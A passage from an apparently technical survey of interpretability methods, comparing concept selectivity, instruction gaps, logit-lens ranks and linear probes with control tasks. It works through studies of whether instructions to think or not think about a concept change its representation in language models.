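Concept selectivity compares the target with a set $B$ of other concepts under the same prompt:

$$K(c \mid p) = S(c \mid p) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} S(b \mid p)$$

The instruction gap compares the same concept under two instructions. If "water" ranks high in every readout because it is a common word, most of that advantage cancels. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, explain that the subtraction is also meant to remove the increase that comes from mentioning the concept. It doesn't remove other effects of the changed wording. If "Think about aquariums" strengthened every concept, the gap for aquariums might look the same as if it had strengthened only aquariums.

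Concept selectivity deals with that problem because a change that strengthens all concepts equally cancels out. But the prompt mentions aquariums and not bicycles, so a high value may reflect only that mention. Selectivity also depends on the set of comparison concepts, $B$. Adding "fish" to $B$ would lower the selectivity of "aquarium" without any change in the hidden state. The frequency-matched margin is a form of concept selectivity in which $B$ contains equally common words.

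A researcher can combine the two by computing the instruction gap for the target and subtracting the average gap for the other concepts under the same pair of prompts. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a vision-language model. The model receives a picture of an object Y and outputs "This is a photo of a Y" under an instruction either to imagine an unrelated object X or not to think about X. At layers 37 to 61, X was stronger under the "imagine" instruction for 95 to 99% of the concepts tested. For a third object that neither instruction mentioned, the share was between 35 and 59%, roughly what one would expect if the instruction had no effect on it. The instruction therefore affected the named concept specifically. These percentages reflect only the direction of each difference, not its size.

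### When prominence and selectivity disagree

In an invented example, three models have vocabularies of 100,000 tokens, and a researcher records the rank of "aquarium" under each instruction.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank under "think" | 3 | 400 | 20,000 |
| Rank under "don't think" | 5 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Gap in log-rank | 0.22 | 1.70 | 0.48 |
| Gap in percentile rank | 0.00002 | 0.196 | 0.400 |
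| Gap in reciprocal rank | 0.133 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |

The concept is far more prominent in model A than in model B, but the instruction has a larger effect on its rank in model B. The instruction improves the rank by a factor of 50 in model B and by a factor of less than 2 in model A.

The difference in prominence is hard to see in percentile rank, which under "think" is 0.99998 in model A and 0.9960 in model B. Percentile rank also exaggerates the difference in selectivity, because model B's gap is about 8 times model A's in log-rank but 9,800 times in percentile rank. The most selective model is B by log-rank, A by reciprocal rank, and C by percentile rank, although "aquarium" never gets near the top of model C's readout. Comparisons of selectivity between models should therefore specify the score used.

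A comparison of selectivity between models also needs to specify whether it is across instructions or across concepts. Suppose unrelated words typically rank 50,000th under "think" in both A and B. Concept selectivity, measured in log-rank, is then 4.22 in model A and 2.10 in model B, so model A separates the target from other concepts more clearly even though its instruction gap is smaller.

Model A's small gap might also be a ceiling effect. The concept already ranks 5th under "don't think", so "think" could improve its log-rank by at most 0.70, by moving it to rank 1. Model B could have gained up to 4.30. The gaps are 32% and 40% of the possible gain, which is a small difference.

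A third prompt that never mentions aquariums helps explain the ceiling. If "aquarium" ranks 40,000th without a mention in both models, the instruction not to think about it improves its log-rank by 3.90 in model A and by 0.30 in model B. In model A, the mention accounts for nearly all of the concept's rise in rank. The instruction gap can't show this because it only compares two prompts that both name the concept.

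### Measuring a concept against its competitors

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) measure concept selectivity by counting how many competing tokens the target outranks, rather than by taking a difference between averages. They wanted to know why vision-language models give wrong answers about images, such as "green" for a red traffic light. If the hidden states at the traffic light's position in the image favour "red" over other colours, the model encoded the correct colour but didn't use it in its answer.

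The researchers apply the logit lens to each image position and take the best rank among the forms of the target word, $r^+$. The score is the share of competing tokens $T^-$ with a worse rank:

$$s = \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u \in T^-} \mathbb{1}\{\text{rank}(u) > r^+\}$$

The score measures selectivity within a category and is nearly independent of prominence. It is 1 if "red" ranks 900th and every other colour ranks below 1,000th, even though no colour is near the top of the list. It is below 1 if "red" ranks 2nd and "green" ranks 1st. With one target token and the rest of the vocabulary as competitors, the score is the token's percentile rank, apart from ties.

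Because the score uses the best rank among a target's forms, a target with several forms has an advantage over competing tokens, which count individually. With $m$ forms and random ranks, the expected score is $m/(m+1)$. This is 0.5 for one form but 0.8 for four, so a score of 0.8 may be no better than chance. Veikherman and colleagues avoid a fixed cutoff by training a small classifier on the scores from all layers. The classifier can learn the normal score for each colour.

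Tests on LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B compared this rank-based method with one that uses the highest probability the lens gives the target. Each method was judged by the chance that it scores an attribute the object has above one it lacks, which is 0.5 for guessing. For colours, the rank-based method reached 0.97 in LLaVA and 0.94 in Qwen, while the probability-based method reached 0.79 and 0.78. Results for materials and shapes were similar. This supports comparing a target with its competitors, but part of the advantage may come from the rank-based method keeping a separate score for each layer, while the other reduced all layers to one number.

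Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, use a share instead. They studied single neurons (individual entries in a network's activations) in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. A neuron's saliency for a concept is the normalised mutual information between the two, which is 0 if the neuron's activity gives no information about the concept and 1 at most. Selectivity is the concept's share of the neuron's total saliency:

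$$\text{selectivity}(i, j) = \frac{\text{saliency}(i, j)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\text{saliency}(i, c)}$$

This share depends on the number of concepts $C$. Suppose a neuron has a saliency of 0.30 for heart failure and 0.02 for every other diagnosis. The same neuron has a selectivity of 0.39 in a set of 24 diagnoses and 0.04 in a set of 354. Knauer and colleagues used 24 broad categories of diagnosis, 282 narrower ones and 354 specific ones. Their significant results split into two clusters, and the broad categories had higher selectivity, which they attribute to the normalisation.

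They also shuffled the labels many times to find which values exceed chance, and fewer than 1% of neurons passed the tests for both saliency and selectivity. Shuffling shows whether a value is surprising for a given set of concepts, but it doesn't make values from differently sized sets comparable. Comparing values requires using the same sets. The share also requires scores that are never negative, so it works for probabilities but not for log-rank or cosine similarity. Concept selectivity as a difference works with negative scores too, and its expected value doesn't shrink just because $B$ contains more concepts of the same kind.

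Another variant compares inputs instead of concepts. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks sentences by how strongly a neuron responds to them and checks whether those about the target concept come first. Its score is average precision, the mean of the precision values at each sentence about the concept, where precision is the share of sentences up to that point that are about the concept. If there are two such sentences and they rank 1st and 3rd, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. A neuron can score well even if it responds weakly, because only the order of the sentences matters. Probe selectivity instead compares real labels with arbitrary ones.

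### What the instruction gap responds to

A positive gap might come from the word "don't" rather than the instruction. To test this, Lindsey used prompts that mention the concept positively or negatively but don't tell the model to think about it, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". In Claude Opus 4.1, the gaps between such pairs were much weaker or absent. But when one prompt said "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded" and the other threatened punishment instead, the gap was very similar to that of the direct instruction. When the condition was whether the user thinks about aquariums ("If I think about..."), the reward and punishment prompts again differed little or not at all. So neither negation alone nor a promise of reward alone explains the effect.

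Lindsey suggests that the model marks some of the text as worth attending to, and that attention heads then carry the concept forward more strongly. *internal state control is a general property of llms*, the replication on 14 open models, considers this more likely than any kind of self-monitoring, partly because the gap also appeared in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Results from Thompson and colleagues also support this explanation. They trained Gemma 3 27B to detect concept vectors added to its hidden states. It reached 100% accuracy, but this ability transferred only to a limited extent to the "think" and "don't think" task. None of this work identifies the attention heads involved, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

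The size of the gap depends on the wording of the negative instruction. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, "don't think about X" suppressed the concept less than instructions to ignore it. The same prompts gave no larger gap in the 14 open models, where the measure was cosine similarity with concept vectors instead of J-lens readouts. The two studies used different models and different measures, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

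Gurnee and colleagues also included a prompt without any instruction. They counted a trial as positive if the target reached the top of the J-lens readout at any layer and position. Searching so many places could easily produce hits by chance, but the rate of positive trials was close to zero without an instruction. The rate was substantial under "think about" instructions and much lower, but not zero, under "ignore" instructions.

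They also produced a gap without naming the concept in either prompt, so attention can't simply have copied the word from there. The model read the same passage after being asked either to predict the next word, which had to be an adjective, or to name that word's part of speech. Words for "adjective" appeared among the lens's top ten tokens at three positions in the passage after the second question and at none after the first. The model still predicted an adjective after the first question, so it used the information in that case too. The gap shows that the question changed what the lens could read, not that the information was missing.

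### The white bear study

People who try not to think of a white bear may end up thinking of it more. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested whether something similar happens in language models. They used 17 concepts, many of them sensitive topics such as violence, self-harm and fraud, and 136 contexts, each in five versions. For the white bear, every version began with "Describe an arctic environment."

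| Condition | Added instruction |
|---|---|
| Absent | None |
| Mentioned | Include white bear in the description. |
| Directly suppressed | Do not mention white bear. |
| Indirectly suppressed | Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions. |
| Unrelated suppression | Do not mention flowers. |

For each concept and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish text about the concept from similar text without it. They used the probe's output, between 0 and 1, to measure the concept's strength. Their main comparison is the score under suppression minus the score in the absent condition. The prompt names or describes the concept in only one of these two conditions, so the difference is not an instruction gap in the sense used here.

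Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison across three models used indirect suppression and averaged the hidden states over all token positions. Averaged over layers, the probe scores were:

| Model | Absent | Indirectly suppressed | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 |

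A suppressed concept was thus easier to recover than an absent one, but harder than a mentioned one. Ramnauth and Scassellati point out that this is weaker than the strongest form of the human effect, in which suppressing a concept would make it more accessible than an ordinary mention does. Gurnee and colleagues compare suppression with no instruction at all when they draw their white bear analogy, and by that weaker standard both studies find the effect.

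The table doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, because the "mentioned" prompt contains the words "white bear" and the indirect one only describes the animal. Direct suppression allows a fairer comparison because its prompt also names the concept. At the concept's own tokens in Llama, the scores from layer 8 onwards were between 0.82 and 0.86 for suppressed concepts and between 0.87 and 0.90 for mentioned ones. The difference was at most 0.074. At layer 0, both scores were 0.802. That layer holds the input vectors, before the model has processed the instruction, so the probe was already detecting the words themselves. The presence of those words probably also explains much of the large difference from the absent condition.

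In some early layers, suppressed concepts scored higher than mentioned ones. At the last token of the prompt, the layer 3 scores were 0.667 for suppressed concepts, 0.366 for mentioned ones and 0.389 for absent ones. But "Do not mention white bear." ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description." continues for three more words, so the difference may reflect how far the last token is from the concept's name. Ramnauth and Scassellati chose layer 3 because the scores for suppressed and absent concepts differed most there, so it isn't typical of the network.

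The semantic similarity between the model's text and the target concept was 0.284 under direct suppression, 0.275 without an instruction, and 0.299 when the instruction forbade an unrelated concept. The comparison with the last condition isn't quite fair, because the model was still free to name the target and did so in 12.3% of its answers. Still, the small increase under suppression is not good evidence that the forbidden concept in particular leaks into the text.

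Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report that the forbidden word does become more likely. They tested nine open models on 5,000 prompts that said "do not mention X", followed by distracting text of varying length. They measured the word's output probability and did not examine the hidden states. The probability rose immediately after the instruction in most models, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no increase. But one of their baselines leaves out the whole instruction, including the word, and the other is the same prompt with much more text after it. Neither baseline shows whether forbidding a word makes it more likely than mentioning it in another way, so the result is compatible with the order that Ramnauth and Scassellati found.

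### One gap, three instruments

A replication of the copying experiment on Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, gives a better idea of how much the gap depends on how it is measured. The replication used Lindsey's concepts and sentences, again read the hidden states only on the copied tokens, and added a prompt that asks for the sentence without mentioning a concept.

The first measure was the cosine similarity between the hidden state and a concept vector. Lindsey's method for making the vectors worked poorly on this model. Vectors made from hidden states on the concept word itself, in four short sentences, were better at identifying text that was about a concept but didn't name it. With these vectors, similarity was higher under the "think" instruction than under "don't think", starting at about layer 30. The difference was small compared with the usual variation between unrelated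 concepts. Similarity under "don't think" was barely distinguishable from similarity when the concept wasn't mentioned.

The second instrument was a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic. For each concept, the researcher selected up to five features that responded to its name and not to the names of other concepts. One of the features selected for "blood" responded to blood and related medical terms. The selected features were active under the "think" instruction and almost never active under "don't think".

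The third was a natural language autoencoder, which takes a single hidden state and writes a description of it. For one token copied while the model was told to think about blood, the description mentioned "a crimson stain". Under the other two prompts, it described a sentence exercise. GPT-4.1 scored how clearly each description referred to the concept, from 0 to 100, for 8 concepts and 16 sentences:

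| Score | Under "think" | Under "don't think" | Without a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 54.4 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Average of the highest score in each sentence | 91.4 | 10.3 | 0.2 |

All three instruments show a gap in the same direction, which is good evidence that the gap is real in this model. Its size differs between them, and the researcher concludes that the effect is large and the concept vector measures it crudely. That is plausible, because cosine similarity divides by the length of the whole hidden state, most of which has nothing to do with the concept. But the other two instruments tend to produce clear-cut results. A sparse autoencoder sets most features to zero, which can erase a weak trace of the concept under "don't think", and a short description may leave out anything minor. The researcher also checked only a few of the feature selections by hand, so there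 are no reliable overall statistics for the features.

In the Gemma replication, the concept was nearly absent under "don't think". This seems to contradict the white bear study, where suppressed concepts scored far above absent ones. The most likely reason is that the white bear study included the tokens of the instruction, while the Gemma replication left them out. The two studies also used different models and instruments, and Lindsey found that Claude models often represent the concept above baseline on the copied tokens even under "don't think".

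The meaning of the gap is less certain. Lindsey acknowledges that a stronger concept may be a by-product of the model preparing to write about it, and added "Don't write anything else" to the prompt to make this less likely. This only partly worked in Gemma. The model failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of 2,500 "think" trials, compared with 4 of 2,500 "don't think" trials. Most of the "think" failures occurred because the model worked the concept into the sentence. The replication excluded the failed trials, which probably made the measured gap smaller. In the remaining trials, the concept was strongest on words such as "the" and "of", where its name could have come next. Lindsey found similar peaks on single tokens in Claude, but no obvious pattern in their positions. At least in Gemma, then, part of the gap probably comes from the model's tendency to write the word.

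## Using probes and checking what they show

A concept's rank depends on the directions that a lens assigns to vocabulary tokens. A probe learns its own directions from labelled examples, so it can detect information that no token's direction picks up. But it can also detect something other than the concept, or memorise its examples, and most of the work in a probing study is ruling out these two possibilities.

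### Training a linear probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects hidden states from one layer and one token position and gives each a label. For passages in 20 languages, the label is the language. The probe has one row of numbers per label and turns a hidden state into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(A h + b)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A$ and the constants $b$ so that the correct labels get high probabilities. The model's own weights don't change.

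The formula resembles the logit lens, but the rows of the unembedding matrix come from the model, while the rows of $A$ are learned from labels. The lens therefore needs no labels and can reveal a concept the researcher never thought of. A probe can use any direction in the hidden state, but it only chooses among the classes it was given, so chance accuracy is 5% with 20 equally common languages.

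Suppose hidden states have three entries, and the unembedding rows are (1, 0, 0) for "Korean" and (0, 1, 0) for "Japanese". The hidden state is (2, 2, 1) for Korean passages and (2, 2, −1) for Japanese ones. The logit lens gives both words the same score for every passage. A probe with the rows (0, 0, 1) for Korean and (0, 0, −1) for Japanese classifies every passage correctly.

Hidden states in Qwen3.6-27B have 5,120 entries, so a linear probe for 20 languages has 102,400 weights. When there are fewer training examples than entries, such a probe can usually reproduce any labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on those examples is not evidence about the model.

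### Splitting the data, choosing a layer and setting a floor

The test examples have to use items that don't appear in the training set, even in a different prompt. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) put each word into eight differently phrased prompts. If "The first letter of dog is" were in the training set and "What letter does dog start with?" in the test set, a probe could succeed by recognising "dog", so Nadaf kept all eight prompts for each word in the same set. Of 591 probes that had the correct answer among their top ten for at least 95% of the training examples, 426 did so for fewer than 10% of the test examples.

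Researchers also have to choose the layer using the training data. When Mazaheri reported a language probe's accuracy at its best layer, it ranged from 64% to 84% depending on the prompt. Choosing the layer on a held-out part of the training set gave 57.5% to 80.8%. Reporting the best layer would have added roughly 3 to 6 percentage points.

The floor is the accuracy the same procedure reaches when the labels are meaningless. The researcher finds it by shuffling the labels and repeating every step, including the choice of layer. Mazaheri's floor was 9% rather than 5% because the layer choice was repeated too.

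Shuffled labels should keep any pattern that lets a probe guess them without the concept. *Refit the Probe* (2026) examines tasks in which the correct label changes from token to token, such as keeping track of nested brackets. Some labels are more common at certain positions, so the study moved whole series of labels from one sequence to another, keeping each label at its original position. Over ten such shuffles, average accuracy on the bracket task stayed between 24.15% and 24.32%, close to the 24.23% that comes from knowing only the position. Probes trained on the real labels reached 100%.

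*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes separate successful from failed hidden states taken along a model's written reasoning. Success rates differ by position in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The study measures AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random success above a random failure. AUROC was higher with real labels than with shuffled ones for all 50 probes, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

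Shuffled labels don't help when the classes differ in an obvious way unrelated to the concept. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to look for benchmark questions that a model may have seen in training, by comparing two sets of questions. The sets may also differ in wording, so the study requires a second control, the strongest classifier one can build from the surface differences alone.

### Control tasks and probe selectivity

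A probe can succeed even on new sentences by memorising labels for individual words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether high accuracy means that a model represents a property or that the probe has learned the task by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

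Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. For the sentence "They run the long run", the labels might be:

| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| They | Pronoun | Noun |
| run | Verb | Determiner |
| the | Determiner | Verb |
| long | Adjective | Noun |
| run | Noun | Determiner |

The two uses of "run" have different real tags but the same control tag. No grammatical property predicts the control tags, so a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's tag. Probe selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the control tags. If a probe gets all five real tags and two of the five control tags right, its selectivity is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. If it gets all five control tags right too, its selectivity is 0, and its perfect score on the real task could come from memorisation.

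Control accuracy has a ceiling, because a probe can't have memorised a word that never occurred in training. If 95% of the test words occurred in training and the probe guesses correctly on 10% of the rest, the ceiling is 95.5%.

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with small neural networks, which can combine entries of the hidden state in nonlinear ways. On ELMo's first layer, the results were:

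| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 percentage points higher than the linear probe on the real task but was far better at memorising. It also made some errors that the linear probe mostly avoided, such as tagging "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two cues, the final "s" and the signs of a proper name. Dropout, the usual way to limit such a probe, did not reliably make it more selective.

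Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy alone also barely distinguishes a model that has learned from context from one that has not. On an untrained version of the network, probes were still 96.3% accurate, though their selectivity was lower, at 20.6.

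Control tasks and shuffled labels test different things. In a control task, most test words also occur in training, so a probe can raise its score by memorising their labels. Memorising doesn't help when a researcher shuffles the labels and tests on new items, so the result shows how high a probe can score through guessing and the choice of layer alone.

### Objections to selectivity

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as an indication that the model genuinely encodes the property. The most basic objection is that the question behind it makes no sense. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and a hidden state $R$, that is, how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the label. A probe's average loss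 on new data gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - \text{loss}$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the hidden state is known, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If the labels contain 3 bits of uncertainty and a probe's loss is 0.5 bits, the hidden state provides at least 2.5 bits of information about the label. A probe with a loss of 0.3 bits raises that bound to 2.7. On this view, a researcher should always use the most accurate probe, however complex, because a probe can't extract information that the hidden state doesn't contain.

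A model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. If different sentences always lead to different hidden states, the hidden states also contain no less. The hidden states of any model, trained or not, then "encode" anything that one can work out from the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues accept this awkward consequence of the argument. Mutual information doesn't measure how easy the information is to extract, which is what matters.

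Pimentel and colleagues propose comparing the hidden state with a version that lacks context. In their tests, the language model BERT provided more information about parts of speech than such a baseline in only 5 of 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words, the advantage was at most 12%.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original question. They write a probe's loss as

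$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of labels given the hidden state and $q$ is the probe's estimate. A low loss can come from a large second term or a small third one, which they identify with the two explanations, an informative hidden state and a probe that learned the task. But the KL divergence is never negative, so the loss can't fall below $H(T \mid R)$ however good the probe is. The formula explains why two probes can differ on the same hidden states. It doesn't show that a probe can supply missing information.

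Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and Pimentel and colleagues' baseline have essentially the same error if the randomisation is perfect. Their experiments support this only weakly. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They call this high because it is comparable to the correlations between other pairs of criteria, but two criteria so weakly correlated could easily favour different probes.

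A more practical objection is that control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced a trained model with a random one, control accuracy dropped substantially under all three probing methods tested. Control accuracy also varies with the hidden states in Hewitt and Liang's own results. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives a linear probe's control accuracy as 75.7% in the untrained network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Low selectivity may therefore mean that words are easy to identify from a hidden state, rather than that the state represents grammar poorly.

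*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. This measure penalises a probe for complexity as well as errors, and the method does not use control tasks to tune the probe.

Despite these objections, selectivity is still useful for choosing between probes and detecting memorisation. The objections do undermine the stronger reading of selectivity, because a selective probe may still use a property that merely correlates with the concept, and the score changes with features of the hidden state unrelated to the concept.

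### When the lens and the probe disagree

Nadaf applied the logit lens and a probe to the same hidden states in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The 12 tasks included giving a country's capital, a verb's past tense and a word's first letter.

The study was originally about steering. For each task, Nadaf averaged the hidden states over prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over prompts without them. Adding this difference to a hidden state often made the model do the task. In 10 of the 72 model-task combinations, steering worked even though the logit lens had the correct token in its top ten for fewer than 10% of the unsteered prompts, even at the best layer. A simplified tuned lens closed only one of these gaps between steering and decoding.

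Nadaf then trained probes with 1,024 hidden units on every other layer. The control probes had the same design, but each item had a random label from the same task. Nadaf counted an answer as decodable if the probe's top-10 accuracy was at least 0.10 and exceeded the control's by at least 0.05. The table shows top-10 accuracy for the ten combinations, with the probe at its best layer and the control at the same layer.

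| Model | Task | Logit lens | Probe, real labels | Probe, control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, instruct | First letter | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 | 0.57 |
| Llama, base | Capital | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 | 0.27 |
| Llama, base | Category of a noun | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 | 0.26 |
| Llama, instruct | First letter | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 | 0.18 |
| Mistral, instruct | Capital | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 | 0.11 |
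| Llama, base | First letter | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 | 0.02 |
| Mistral, instruct | Synonym | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.01 |
| Gemma, instruct | Colour of an object | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 | −0.05 |
| Llama, base | Colour of an object | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 | −0.06 |
| Mistral, instruct | Colour of an object | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 | −0.10 |

The probe succeeded in the first five rows. The clearest result is for first letters in Gemma, where the best readout was at layer 38 of 42. Many words share a first letter, so a probe can learn to detect "f" from some words and recognise it in others. The lens could still have failed partly because the researcher has to look for the right version of the token (" F", "F" or "f"), while a probe learns to give whichever version the labels use.

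The results for capitals are less convincing. Nearly every country has its own capital, so after a split by item, the correct answer for a test country was usually never a label in training, and a probe can hardly learn to output such a token. This probably explains why, in the base version of Gemma, the logit lens had the capital in its top ten 93% of the time and the probe never did. The same thing happened with past tenses and plurals, where the lens scored 0.63 to 1.00 across the six models and the probe scored 0.00 to 0.08. The probe's successes with capitals may come from names that begin with the same token. In Mistral, the probe's score of 0.118 corresponds to about two of the roughly 18 test countries.

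The object-colour task shows why the control is necessary. It has only about eight colours, so a top-ten list can include all of them, and a probe can score well without using the hidden state. In all six models, the probe scored between 0.82 and 0.88 with real labels and between 0.88 and 0.99 with control labels, so Nadaf would have reported six false positives without the control.

However, Nadaf also counts the three colour results in the table as cases where no method could recover the answer, and the test is too weak to show that. The control scored at least 0.88, so even a perfect probe could beat it by at most 0.12. In the base version of Gemma, the logit lens had the right colour in its top ten 73% of the time, but the probe's selectivity was negative. Counting only the probe's first choice would have been a better test.

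Nadaf describes the control as Hewitt and Liang's, but the test items were new, so memorising couldn't help the control probe. Its score is therefore closer to a baseline from shuffled labels. Nadaf also reports both scores at the layer where the real probe did best, which favours the real probe and is another reason not to rely on the smaller differences.

The gap between steering and the lens may partly come from how the study scored them. It usually counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, but counted the lens as successful only if it showed the answer as the next token. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token scores, so an answer missing there may still appear later in the output.

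### One passage, five instructions

Mazaheri compared prominence and decodability under more controlled conditions. Each item consists of a passage in one of 20 languages, a table that assigns letters to four languages, and one of five instructions. For a Japanese passage, they were:

| Condition | Instruction | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | "Continue the passage. Write the next sentence." | The real next sentence | 61.5% |
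| Name | "What language is the passage written in?" | Japanese | 98.0% |
| Look up | "What symbol corresponds to the language of the passage?" | K | 94.0% |
| Question mark | "Does the passage contain a question mark?" | No | 94.0% |
| Supplied | "Treat the language as Swedish. Which symbol is it?" | V | 100% |

The passage and the table are the same in every condition, and the prompt always ends with "Answer:". Mazaheri compared the scores Qwen3.6-27B gave to a few candidate answers at the last token, without having it generate any text.

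In the main comparison, the language's percentile rank was 0.089 higher when the model had to look up the letter than in the question-mark condition (95% interval 0.080 to 0.098, 200 passages). Accuracy was the same in both conditions, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the increase. The difficulty isn't matched exactly, because the question about the question mark has two possible answers and the question about the letter has four. Corrected for guessing, accuracy was 92% for the letter and 88% for the question mark.

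Looking up a letter also involves using the table, which could itself affect the rank. The "supplied" condition keeps the table but removes the need to identify the language. The real language still ranked 0.050 higher when the model had to identify it than in the supplied condition, and the difference had the same sign in three other models. Accuracy also differed between the two conditions (94% against 100%). The main effect also appeared in a task that involved tracking objects as they swap places, where the difference in percentile rank was 0.179.

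Mazaheri then trained a linear probe to identify the language from the hidden state at the last token. The probe used a single matrix for four of the conditions (all except "supplied"), and no test passage appeared in training. Accuracy ranged from 57.5% for the question mark to 80.8% for naming the language, against a floor of 9.0%. The probe could therefore decode the language even when the task did not require it.

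The 9% floor from shuffled labels is arguably too low. Each prompt has a table of four languages, one of which is correct, so a probe that only detected which languages were listed could reach 25% by picking one of them. Shuffling the labels breaks the connection between the table and the correct language, so the 9% doesn't account for this shortcut. The conclusion still holds, because 57.5% is more than twice 25%.

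Probes trained on one condition transferred poorly to the other at first. A probe trained on the question-mark prompts identified the language in only 17.5% of the look-up prompts. After Mazaheri subtracted each condition's average hidden state, accuracy rose to 62.5%. The languages thus seem to differ along similar directions in both conditions, although the hidden states for the two conditions lie in different regions. Mazaheri added the subtraction after seeing the first results, so the shared probe is stronger evidence.

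The instruction changed the language's prominence much more clearly than its decodability. But the probe was also more accurate when the task required the language, so the higher rank could partly reflect more information about the language at the last token. Mazaheri's experiments with copied hidden states suggest that attention does bring more of this information there when the task requires it.

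### What a probe and a rank can each establish

A probe that clearly beats the right floor on new items shows that the hidden states contain information about the label, in a form that a simple formula can use. A rank can't show whether that information is present or absent. In the question-mark condition, more than a thousand tokens scored above "Korean" for one Korean passage even at layer 45, yet the shared probe identified the language of most passages in that condition. A probe also works for properties that no token names, such as whether a step of reasoning belongs to a successful attempt.

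A concept's rank shows how it compares with the rest of the vocabulary in a single hidden state. Probe accuracy can't show this, because it is measured over many examples and compares only a few classes. A probe could identify the language 80% of the time whether "Korean" was the top token in the lens readout or one of thousands with similar scores. A lens also needs no examples of the right answer, which helps with capitals and past tenses, where every item has its own answer.

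Failures with either method are weak evidence that the information is absent. A concept can rank poorly because the information lies along a direction the lens doesn't read. As *Excess Separability* points out, a linear probe that fails shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at that layer and position. If the test answers never occurred in training, the probe may fail even when the property is linearly decodable there.

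A study needs both a probe and a rank measurement on the same hidden states to claim that an instruction makes a concept more prominent and not merely present. The probe has to beat its floor under both instructions being compared, and the rank has to differ between them.

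## Comparing models of different sizes and architectures

A cosine similarity of 0.05 between a hidden state and a concept vector can be a clear signal in one model and noise in another. Ranks have a similar problem, because a token is ranked against more alternatives in a vocabulary of 250,000 than in one of 32,000. Comparisons between models have to correct for these differences, and even then the evidence on model size is mixed. When Claude models are told to think about a concept, the concept tends to be more prominent in the larger models. The instruction gap does not increase with size in open models, and among Claude models it was larger in the older and less capable ones.

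### Vocabulary and tokenisation

Percentile rank corrects for vocabulary size, but it can overcorrect. Many of the extra tokens in a larger vocabulary are rare words, fragments or words in other scripts, which may seldom rank near the top when the text is in English. If none of them outranks the target, a rank of 100 should count the same in the larger vocabulary as in the smaller one, but its percentile is higher in the larger one. A researcher can avoid this by ranking the target only among the tokens that both vocabularies contain.

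Another option is to rank the target within a fixed list of competitors, such as the names of 20 languages, so that vocabulary size doesn't directly affect the result. However, this measures concept selectivity rather than prominence.

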